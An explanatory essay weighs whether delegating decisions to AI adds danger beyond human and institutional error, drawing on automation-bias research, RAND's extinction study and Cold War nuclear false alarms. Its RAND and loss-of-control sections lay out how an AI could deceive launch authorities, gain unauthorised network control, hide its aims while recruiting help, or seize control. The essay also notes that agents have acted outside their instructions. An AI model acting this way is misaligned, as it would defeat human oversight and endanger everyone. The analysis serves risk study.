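# Whether delegating decisions to AI is more dangerous than human error, or mainly amplifies institutional failure

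## The question and the terms it needs

Delegating to a machine means letting it make a decision, or letting it supply the judgment on which a person decides. A homeowner delegates temperature control to a thermostat, and a driver who follows a satnav's directions delegates the choice of route, even while steering. Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and armed forces have delegated decisions for decades, mostly to software that followed fixed rules. Much of the newer software is artificial intelligence (AI) that has learned from data. This includes large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce and reason in language, and which underlie today's chatbots. It also includes AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps by using tools, for example to open files, send messages or run programs.

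People disagree about whether delegating decisions to AI is more dangerous than leaving them to humans. Some think AI adds little to the danger, or only magnifies the failings of whoever uses it, because people and institutions already make catastrophic mistakes and some already hold weapons that could kill hundreds of millions. Others think that handing over judgment creates kinds of failure that had no human equivalent, and weakens the human check that ought to catch them. The two sides are often arguing about different claims.

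### Three separate claims

One claim is that AI makes mistakes more often than people do at the same task. Another is that AI makes mistakes that people would not make. The last is that AI speeds up and enlarges the faults an organisation already has.

The claim about rates has been studied the longest, and the evidence from forecasting goes against it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) recounts that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that algorithms did better than people. A later analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour found that algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. Those algorithms were mostly statistical formulas built for a single task, so the result does not necessarily apply to general-purpose AI systems, for which the evidence is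 harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Without results for doctors, or for patients using a search engine, on the same questions, that figure cannot show whether AI errs more often than people. Such figures also go out of date quickly because models are improving fast.

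The claim that AI and human errors differ in kind concerns failure modes, the distinct ways in which a system can go wrong. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that societies have built their safeguards around human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. These checks work because human mistakes follow patterns. They cluster at the edges of what a person knows and increase with fatigue, and the person making them will often admit to not knowing. Schneier and Sanders found no such pattern in the language models of early 2025, which made errors at seemingly random points and with undiminished confidence. Their description is nearly two years old and may fit current models less well. The worry about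 safeguards doesn't depend entirely on that description, because a check designed for tired people can miss the errors of a system that never tires, even if those errors become rare. Some model errors also resemble human ones. A small change in wording can change a model's answer, as pollsters know it can change a person's.

An institutional failure is a harm that traces back to an organisation's data, staffing, rules, incentives or culture, rather than to one person's slip or one device's fault. A restaurant that schedules a single cook for a full house will sooner or later serve undercooked chicken, whoever the cook is. Software without AI can enlarge such a failure. In 1999 Britain began installing an accounting system called Horizon in about 14,000 post office branches. According to TechTarget's *What is automation bias*, the Post Office relied on Horizon's miscalculations and wrongly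 prosecuted more than 700 branch managers for theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, despite contrary evidence and warnings from inside the organisation. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it, rather than from the technology, and that armed forces can reduce these risks through testing, training and doctrine.

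Any one, any two or all three of these claims can be true. An insurer might buy software that makes fewer mistakes than its claims handlers, but makes them on odd cases that no handler would have got wrong, and that applies an already unfair rule to every customer. The claim about error rates would then be false and the other two true. Showing that the software is more accurate would not address the worry about strange errors, nor would a list of strange errors refute the claim that the insurer's rule is to blame.

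### What "more dangerous" depends on

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. With delegated decisions it helps to split the probability in two, because an error that someone catches in time does little damage. The expected harm is then roughly

N × p × (1 − c) × h

where N is the number of decisions, p the share that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that someone catches, and h the average harm from one that gets through.

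A process with a lower error rate can still do more harm, as an invented example shows. Clerks in an office decide 1,000 applications a month and get 5% of them wrong. Colleagues catch four in five of those 50 mistakes, so 10 reach applicants. The office then brings in software that gets only 2% wrong. Its mistakes look unfamiliar and the reviewers have come to trust it, so they catch only one in four of the 20, and 15 reach applicants. If the reviewers caught three in four, only 5 would get through and the software would be the safer choice. If lower costs led the office to take on 10,000 applications a month, the 15 would become 150 with no change in accuracy.

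The formula leaves out whether errors happen separately or together. In a correlated failure, many copies or users of one system make the same mistake at once, as when a navigation app sends every driver on a motorway down the same flooded lane. Suppose 100 offices each have a 1% chance of going badly wrong in any week. If they fail independently, one fails per week on average, and the chance of all 100 failing in the same week is effectively zero. If they all depend on one system with a 1% chance of failing, the average is still one office per week, but in about one week in 100 they all fail, leaving no working office to notice or take over. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI agents may fail this way when they share an underlying model or tools, though they say evidence from systems in use is limited. People can also fail together, for instance when they have all learned from the same faulty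 manual.

### Who decides and who checks

The chance of catching an error depends heavily on the person's role in the decision. A decision-support system gathers information and recommends an action, but a person formally decides, as when a weather app recommends an umbrella. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each machine decision before it takes effect, as when a phone drafts a reply but its owner must press send. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can step in, like a driver using cruise control with a foot near the brake.

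Military usage differs a little. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three categories in Pentagon policy. Weapons with a human in the loop engage only targets that an operator has selected. Weapons with a human on the loop let operators monitor an attack and halt it. Weapons with a human out of the loop select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them. The Pentagon's "in the loop" is looser than the everyday sense because it covers some "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after a person launches them at a chosen target.

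These labels don't indicate whether the person's presence does any good. Kahn argues that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, and cites catapult launches from US Navy carriers as a case where more human control would be worse. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during these launches because the flight computer sets the angle reliably and manual correction makes a crash more likely. European legislators have tried to specify what useful oversight requires. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act, obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to equip overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

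### Trusting a machine too much or too little

That tendency is called automation bias. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of commission happens when someone follows a wrong automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "no entry" sign. An error of omission happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it, as when a driver pulls out into a cyclist because the blind-spot light stayed dark.

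Following a machine's advice is sensible when the advice is usually better than one's own judgment, so doing so is not in itself a bias. Until the advice is wrong, a person who relies on it for good reason looks the same as one who has stopped thinking. This is one reason organisations are late to notice when this has happened.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct machine advice. Dietvorst and colleagues, who named it, give the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late. The driver will shrug it off, but many drivers would hesitate to use a satnav again if it made the same mistake. They tested the idea in five studies. In some of them, participants used business students' application data to forecast how well the students had done. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's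 forecasts or a human's (their own or, in one study, another participant's). People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) recounts that human-factors researchers call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". False alarms are a frequent cause of disuse. The researchers recommend trust that matches the aid's actual reliability, which is hard for a reviewer who sees hundreds of recommendations a day and seldom learns which were wrong. A reviewer who trusts the aid too much lets its errors through, and one who trusts it too little rejects corrections that would have prevented human errors.

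### Three questions and the right comparison

Anyone reviewing a harm that involved a machine can ask whether people would also have erred without the machine, what the machine changed, and which remedy would have prevented the harm.

The Horizon prosecutions show how the answers can differ. Auditors with paper ledgers can also accuse an innocent person, but Horizon changed a good deal because it miscalculated and, unlike the paper accounts, offered no way to explain a shortfall. Correct software would have removed the false shortfalls, and the Post Office could have stopped prosecuting if it had acted on its internal warnings. Either step might have been enough, so both sides of the wider dispute can cite a case like this as support.

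Asking whether people would have erred too means comparing the machine's decision with the one people would actually have made without it. A perfect decision is the wrong standard because no machine or person meets it. Dietvorst and colleagues list the desire for perfect forecasts among the suggested causes of algorithm aversion, and that desire leads people to keep a worse method. An idealised expert is also the wrong standard if the real alternative was a tired clerk with a backlog. Bengio and colleagues use a related idea, marginal risk, which is how much releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose.

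The comparison is often hard to make, mainly because only one of the two decisions ever happens. Once an office has followed its software, nobody knows for certain what the clerk would have done alone. Experimenters can address this by giving the same task to one group with an automated aid and to another without one. Skitka did this and found that the aided group missed more of the events the aid failed to flag than the unaided group did, but performed better on the task as a whole. Even these experiments can't compare every kind of error. As Skitka points out, an error of commission is only possible when there is an instruction to follow, so the unaided group has no rate of such errors to compare.

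Another method is to record a person's judgment, then show them the machine's advice, and count how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, credits this measure to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. The measure isolates the harm done by wrong advice but leaves out the wrong judgments that good advice corrected, so it can't show whether the person was better off with the machine. People may also rely on the advice less under this test than they do at work, because *Trusting the Tool* lists asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation among the techniques that reduce over-reliance.

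The human standard can shift as well. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. Testing those doctors without the software afterwards would understate how well they performed before using it, and so make the software look better by comparison. In other settings, nobody would have decided the cases without the machine, because no office would have paid staff to examine so many. All of the machine's errors and benefits in those settings are additional.

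## The argument that existing weapons already make humans the main danger

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, which people built and aimed without help from AI. Some researchers conclude that existing weapons of mass destruction already make humans the main danger and that AI adds little to it. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested a version of this idea in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

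### RAND's search for a way AI could cause extinction

Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, described it for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. They asked whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation with survivors did not count.

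The RAND team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, Vermeer writes, humans are too numerous and too scattered for the blasts to reach them all. Detonations over the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists the routes to nuclear use that the team considered. A government could deliberately put AI models into its decision chain. An AI could deceive the people who hold launch authority, using propaganda about an adversary or manipulated technical signals. It could also gain unauthorised control through computer networks while safeguards were weak.

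Disease came closer to being an extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that engineered pandemics might come close to killing everyone. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to reach afterwards. The researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

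Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the plastic people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the report calls this "a true extinction threat" but finds it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. People might therefore carry it out without AI.

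The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as its objective and control the physical systems that create the threat, such as launch systems or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone.

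Vermeer still opposes halting AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Vermeer takes the work to show that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves", and therefore recommends in Scientific American reducing nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, and improving pandemic surveillance. Vermeer also recommends research on AI safety, which would reduce lesser but more certain harms as well.

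Extinction is a very high bar for judging danger. A nuclear war could kill half of humanity without disproving RAND's hypothesis. Vermeer's remark that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident also doesn't rule out an accidental nuclear war. Killing every last survivor would take intent and persistence, but a nuclear war might start simply because a leader believed a false warning. If a government used an AI model in its decision process, the model could produce that warning without having any objective of its own.

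### The general argument

The wider argument that people draw from facts like these has a simple shape:

1. People already have the means to kill hundreds of millions.
2. People and institutions control those means and decide whether to use them.
3. Therefore AI adds little to the danger.

Hardly anyone disputes that people already have weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It is also fair to say that people control nuclear weapons today, and leaders have strong reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves. But the conclusion that humans are the main danger follows only if AI doesn't much change who can get such weapons or how likely the holders are to use them.

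In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues come close to defending the argument. They think a superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost any mental task, is very unlikely to cause human extinction, partly because AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs. They argue that autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be dangerous "with or without superintelligent AI", and that flawed, less intelligent systems are more likely to cause a disaster. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which is only a set of bombs wired to a tape listing the circumstances in which to detonate them. Governments can refuse to build such weapons, and Richards and colleagues count each such decision as a checkpoint where people can intervene.

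This argument is a good reason to worry less about superintelligence, but not a good reason to think that delegation adds little danger. The machine in the film is dangerous because someone gave it the decision. The bombs already existed before then, but people could still choose not to drop them.

Experts disagree sharply about how the danger of AI compares with that of nuclear war. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", while Jacob Coxon of the AI company Anthropic wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20% but calls all such figures wild guesses. The two risks are also hard to rank because one event could count as both, such as a nuclear war that began because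 an AI system misread a radar signal.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more systematic survey of opinion, a Delphi study, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so its results don't contradict RAND's, which concern the deaths of about eight billion people. They also don't show how much AI adds to the danger, because the experts didn't rate the same harms in a world without it.

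### The Argument from Human Frailty

A related argument concerns where to spend effort. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from articles and interviews in the popular press and named it the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean the ordinary limits of people, including poor reasoning, forgetfulness, selfishness and recklessness, and the corresponding limits of groups and organisations. Frailty can enter when engineers design a system carelessly, when users trust it too far, or when regulators look after their own interests. In outline, the argument runs:

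1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If that is so, reducing the relevant frailties will reduce the risk.
3. So reducing the relevant frailties will reduce existential risk from AI.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover need few resources of their own.
6. So those scenarios need few resources of their own.

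Swoboda and colleagues, who take existential risk to mean the risk of human extinction, find the fifth step weak. A reason to work on human failings does not justify working only on those. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying the extreme scenarios first, in which case the two kinds of work overlap.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the first step. Researchers around the world might each act sensibly, yet others could combine their results into something dangerous. A defender can answer that combining results without considering the risk is itself a frailty, as is carelessly delegating research to AI agents. They accept that these points have merit, but object that if a defender finds frailty behind every conceivable harm, the first step becomes true of all technology and uninformative about AI.

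The phrase "institutional failure" can become empty in the same way. If buying a faulty AI system always counts as a failure of the institution that bought it, no harm could count as evidence against the machine. One way to avoid this is to ask which remedy would have prevented the harm. "Better institutions" is an answer only when someone can name the missing rule, check or training, and naming it may require knowing how that particular machine fails.

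Two more of their objections concern whether people can fix their failings in time. The first is that if superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets one chance to respond correctly, whereas with most technologies people have learned from accidents. The second is that human limits may be too hard to overcome. Hinton and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, which casts doubt on anyone's ability to manage it. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument contains an important truth, since reducing familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI, but they reject the further claim that the extreme scenarios therefore need little attention.

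### More danger without more weapons

The yearly danger from a weapon is roughly the harm it would do multiplied by the chance that someone uses it that year. The argument from existing weapons concerns the harm, but AI can raise or lower the chance of use without changing the harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's warning system produces two serious false alarms a year, and that its leaders have a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting on each. The chance of a mistaken launch is then about 2 in 10,000 a year. The country then installs an AI system that cuts false alarms tenfold, to one every five years. Because the new system is so much more reliable, the leaders are also more likely to believe its alarms.

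| | False alarms a year | Chance that leaders act on each | Mistaken launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| With AI, belief rises fivefold | 0.2 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| With AI, belief rises tenfold | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| With AI, belief rises twentyfold | 0.2 | 1 in 500 | 4 in 10,000 |

The break-even point is a tenfold rise in belief. Above that, the AI makes a mistaken war more likely even though it is more accurate. Over 80 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 1.6% without the AI, and with it 0.8% in the better case and 3.1% in the worst.

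A tenfold rise may be reasonable, even though it sounds like gross over-trust. Suppose a real attack would set off an alarm once in a thousand years. About 1 alarm in 2,000 is real if there are two false alarms a year, compared with about 1 in 200 if there is one false alarm every five years. The improved system therefore justifies ten times as much belief in each alarm. If the leaders' readiness to launch rises in step with that belief, they cancel the whole gain in accuracy without making any error of reasoning. Automation bias would then push them past the break-even point.

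Leaders need not respond in this way. They could decide never to launch on a warning alone, however reliable, or could insist on confirmation from a separate source. An officer can also disbelieve a warning, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. These remedies are institutional, which supports the view that institutions are the main problem, although the machine would still create the need for them. The arithmetic shows that a lower rate of false alarms does not settle the matter unless somebody also measures how people's responses change.

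False alarms are one of several ways a nuclear war could start. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), describes how AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Autonomous weapons might knock out command systems or the nuclear weapons themselves very quickly, and AI-based intelligence work might reveal where an opponent keeps its warheads, missiles and submarines. A country with these capabilities could consider striking first with much less fear of retaliation, and its opponent would have to assume that its own arsenal was less safe. A race would also leave governments less time to calm a crisis or negotiate an agreement. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, outlines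 six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely.

People still make the final decision in most of these cases. If a leader fires early for fear of losing the arsenal, an investigator could truthfully blame human judgment, but could also truthfully say that the leader would have waited if AI had not made the submarines easier to find.

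### More people with the means

The argument from existing weapons also assumes that the number of people who control such weapons will stay small. AI could change that by making expert knowledge easier to get. Swoboda and colleagues describe this as one of the main ways researchers think AI could lead to extinction, with biological and chemical weapons the chief concern.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lays out a version of this argument in steps. Some technologies other than AI would threaten humanity if anyone developed them. AI will make these technologies much faster to develop and much more widely accessible. Therefore AI poses an existential risk, even if no AI ever acts against its users. It also lists two counterarguments. Developing a catastrophic technology does not make its use highly likely, as the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 might suggest. And technologies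 capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

The risk that a weapon is used depends heavily on how many holders can act independently. Suppose, with invented figures again, that each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in any year. With nine holders, the chance that at least one uses it is just under 1% a year. With 90, it is almost 9%. The true risk might be higher, because a government can expect retaliation against its cities, while a small group may have no cities to retaliate against. It might also be lower, because people who have the knowledge may lack the materials, skill or patience to use it. The better pandemic surveillance that Vermeer recommends would help no matter who the attacker was, so people who disagree about AI can all support it.

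### The objection that RAND left out loss of control

Critics of the RAND study argue that it should have examined how an AI could take control rather than how one could kill everyone. People who seize power seldom kill the whole population. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' nine million people, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in a comparable way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing extinction by slow, unspectacular means. These critics also see no reason why a system far more capable than its human analysts would limit itself to the three methods the analysts thought of.

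The objection weakens two of RAND's four conditions. An AI in control would not need to run without human maintainers, because the people it ruled could maintain it, and it would not need to aim at extinction from the start. But the Dutch gave in to an army that had already invaded and could occupy their streets. An AI would need some equivalent, such as robots, human followers or control over systems that people can't do without. Organisations that delegate the running of such systems to AI would be giving it some of that control. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, although AI agents have already acted outside their instructions.

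RAND took up the subject within months. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, then examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world. The options were to destroy electronics with pulses from nuclear warheads detonated in space, shut down the internet, or release specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer found none of them reliable. The detonations would do enormous damage to human infrastructure, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for the start of an attack, so an attempt to stop an AI could start a nuclear war. Vermeer concluded that prevention matters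 most, which gives more weight to the danger from AI itself than the earlier remark that humans do not need its help.

### The view that AI could lower the total risk

Others share the fear of human politics and conclude that the world needs advanced AI sooner. They argue that troubles such as a financial crash or a failed harvest would not end civilisation themselves but can make a war more likely, and a war can turn nuclear. If the risk of nuclear war stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one within a century would be 63%. Trade, prosperity and democracy seemed for a time to be reducing the risk, but recent decades have shown how easily such progress reverses. An AI more capable than any statesman, with no nation to favour, might propose settlements that rival states could accept. It might also speed up the development of protective technology, such as ways to make food without sunlight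 after a nuclear war.

If that is right, it is fair to expect anyone who would delay AI to weigh its risks against the risks of going without it. But the argument depends on a generous assumption, because an AI with no national loyalties could still have goals that conflict with everyone's, or could serve whichever government controlled it. Rival governments would also have to trust the AI before its advice could help. Until then, a race to build it could make war more likely for the reasons that *Against racing to AGI* gives, so the danger might rise for years before it fell.

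The case for building advanced AI quickly also depends on how much safer it would become with more time. Suppose that nuclear war has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, that advanced AI would end this risk for good, and that building it now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Waiting ten years would mean accepting a nuclear risk of about 5%. That would be worthwhile if a decade of safety research cut the AI risk to 5%, but not if it cut the risk only to 8%. These numbers are also invented, and the comparison assumes that the two catastrophes are equally bad. They may not be, since RAND found that some people would probably survive even if every warhead were launched. If survivors could rebuild after a nuclear war but an AI catastrophe would leave no one to do so, waiting could be the better choice even with a smaller gain in safety.

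## Nuclear false alarms and the use of AI in nuclear command

Computers gave false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, long before modern AI. Three of the best-known came in 1979, 1980 and 1983. People caught the machine's error each time, so those who want humans to keep control often cite these alarms. But people had also designed and bought the machines and loaded their data.

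The people who judged the warnings had little time. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine offshore can arrive much sooner. A government that waits for the explosions may lose the missiles and communications it needs to strike back. Both countries therefore kept the option of launching before the enemy's warheads landed, which meant acting on what their sensors and computers showed.

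### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack, and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet strike on its way. Officers checked the satellites and radar stations that would have detected real missiles, and none had detected any. They determined within minutes that the alarm was false, but by then fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war.

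Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* trace the warning of an attack to a training tape that someone had mistakenly used on a NORAD computer. NORAD spent four months on tests and analysis to establish the cause (NORAD, 1980). Soviet leaders complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of such errors. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable, but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control.

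The next alarm came seven months later, in the early hours of 3 June 1980. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed missiles approaching. Duty officers phoned NORAD, whose sensors showed nothing, but still sent bomber crews to start their engines. According to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980*, the number of missiles on the screens went from 2 to 0 to 200, which made the operators suspect a fault. The same thing happened on 6 June.

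The cause was a failed computer chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the command posts to confirm that the lines worked. These had the same form as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The Senate Armed Services Committee's chairman asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate, and their *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* recommended further work by the committee. In 1985 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified that the chip cost 46 cents, that repairs and new test arrangements cost over $16 million, and that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

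During one alarm, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 220 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when the aide called a third time to say it was a false alarm. Accounts disagree about which alarm this was. Some date it to June 1980 and blame a faulty computer chip, while the National Security Archive suggests the cause was routine testing of an overworked computer.

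People reading the sensors directly would not have made either mistake, because the sensors had detected nothing. The computers presented an exercise and the effects of a broken part as signs of an attack, and sent these false warnings to people who were ready to act on them. The organisation was also at fault. The GAO found that the Air Force had accepted the NORAD computer in September 1979, two months before the first alarm, despite known deficiencies. The GAO blamed NORAD's computer problems mainly on poor planning and management.

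The fixes were ordinary engineering: NORAD had to keep test data out of the live warning system, check outgoing messages for errors and change the format of its line tests. The GAO judged in 1981 that such changes should prevent a repeat. A better-run organisation would probably have bought or built a better-designed system, which would have prevented these alarms.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a new system of early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and the system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, all with its highest confidence. US-Soviet relations were already very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard earlier that month.

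Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Staff watching the satellite images could not see any missiles, but that did not rule out an attack. Ground radar also showed nothing, but it could not have detected missiles so early in their flight. Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because an opening attack of five missiles would leave the Soviet Union able to destroy the United States in return. He also distrusted the system because it was so new. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) recounts that he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Petrov later said he had thought the alarm was about equally likely to be real or false.

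The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and the software had classed it as missile exhaust. Without the satellites, nobody would have raised an alarm that night. A second satellite viewing the same area from a different angle would have exposed the error, and Soviet engineers later added such a check. The check was a technical fix for a fault the institution had accepted when it put the system into service.

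The human safeguard also depended partly on luck. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he later said that colleagues trained purely as soldiers would have reported an attack. Such a report would not necessarily have led to war, since his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

Another Soviet computer program reinforced an institution's error. VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*). Soviet officials fed it mostly data that fitted their existing belief in American aggression, and its results then seemed to confirm that belief. The program contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet commanders raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. No component had failed, and the remedy would have been to give the program evidence that might have proved its users wrong.

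### Whether such accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that there is little chance to stop a mistake. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, so a cancelled lecture seldom disrupts the rest of it. In a system with both properties, small faults will sometimes combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

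The American alarms fit this description well. A training exercise could reach live displays because the two shared equipment, and bombers were minutes away from a response. Adding safeguards doesn't necessarily help, because each one is another part that can fail. In 1980 the false attack warning travelled in the messages that NORAD sent to check that its lines were working. Perrow also thought such systems make conflicting demands on their staff, as Petrov's job did. Staff need to be free to improvise because the system is complex, but they also need to follow a drill because it is tightly coupled.

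Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, had studied aircraft carriers, where even a junior sailor can stop a landing, and air traffic control. Both had far fewer accidents than their hazards would suggest. The researchers concluded that organisations can run dangerous technology reliably if leaders put safety first, checks overlap, staff train constantly and everyone learns from mistakes.

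The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, even though the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, a record that seemed to favour the optimists. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida, because someone was running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, a tape of a simulated attack caused another false alarm.

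Sagan thought organisations learn badly from nuclear false alarms because the people involved have reasons to hide or play down their mistakes. Petrov's treatment fits this view. His superiors reprimanded him for gaps in his log, and he said rewarding him would have meant blaming those responsible for the satellites.

That no false alarm has led to war is weak evidence for either theory. If each of the three alarms had carried a one-in-three chance of war, there would still have been about a 30% chance of avoiding war. Defenders of well-run organisations can reply that the American checks worked, since officers compared their screens with the sensors and found the error. That defence depends on a second source of information that does not share the first one's faults. AI could supply one, or it could process every source in the same way and so give them all the same fault.

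### AI in warning and command in 2026

There is no public evidence that any country lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, found no public evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered its use in connected systems "all but certain". In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported in June that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mentioned that work on AI continued in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

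Early warning is the most obvious next use of AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan to combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or recognise readings from a faulty sensor. Tools like these might have helped during the false alarms of 1980 and 1983.

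AI warning software would be hard to test. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there is no large set of real ones. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and to judge it accurately only with experience. People who work in nuclear warning have few chances to gain that experience.

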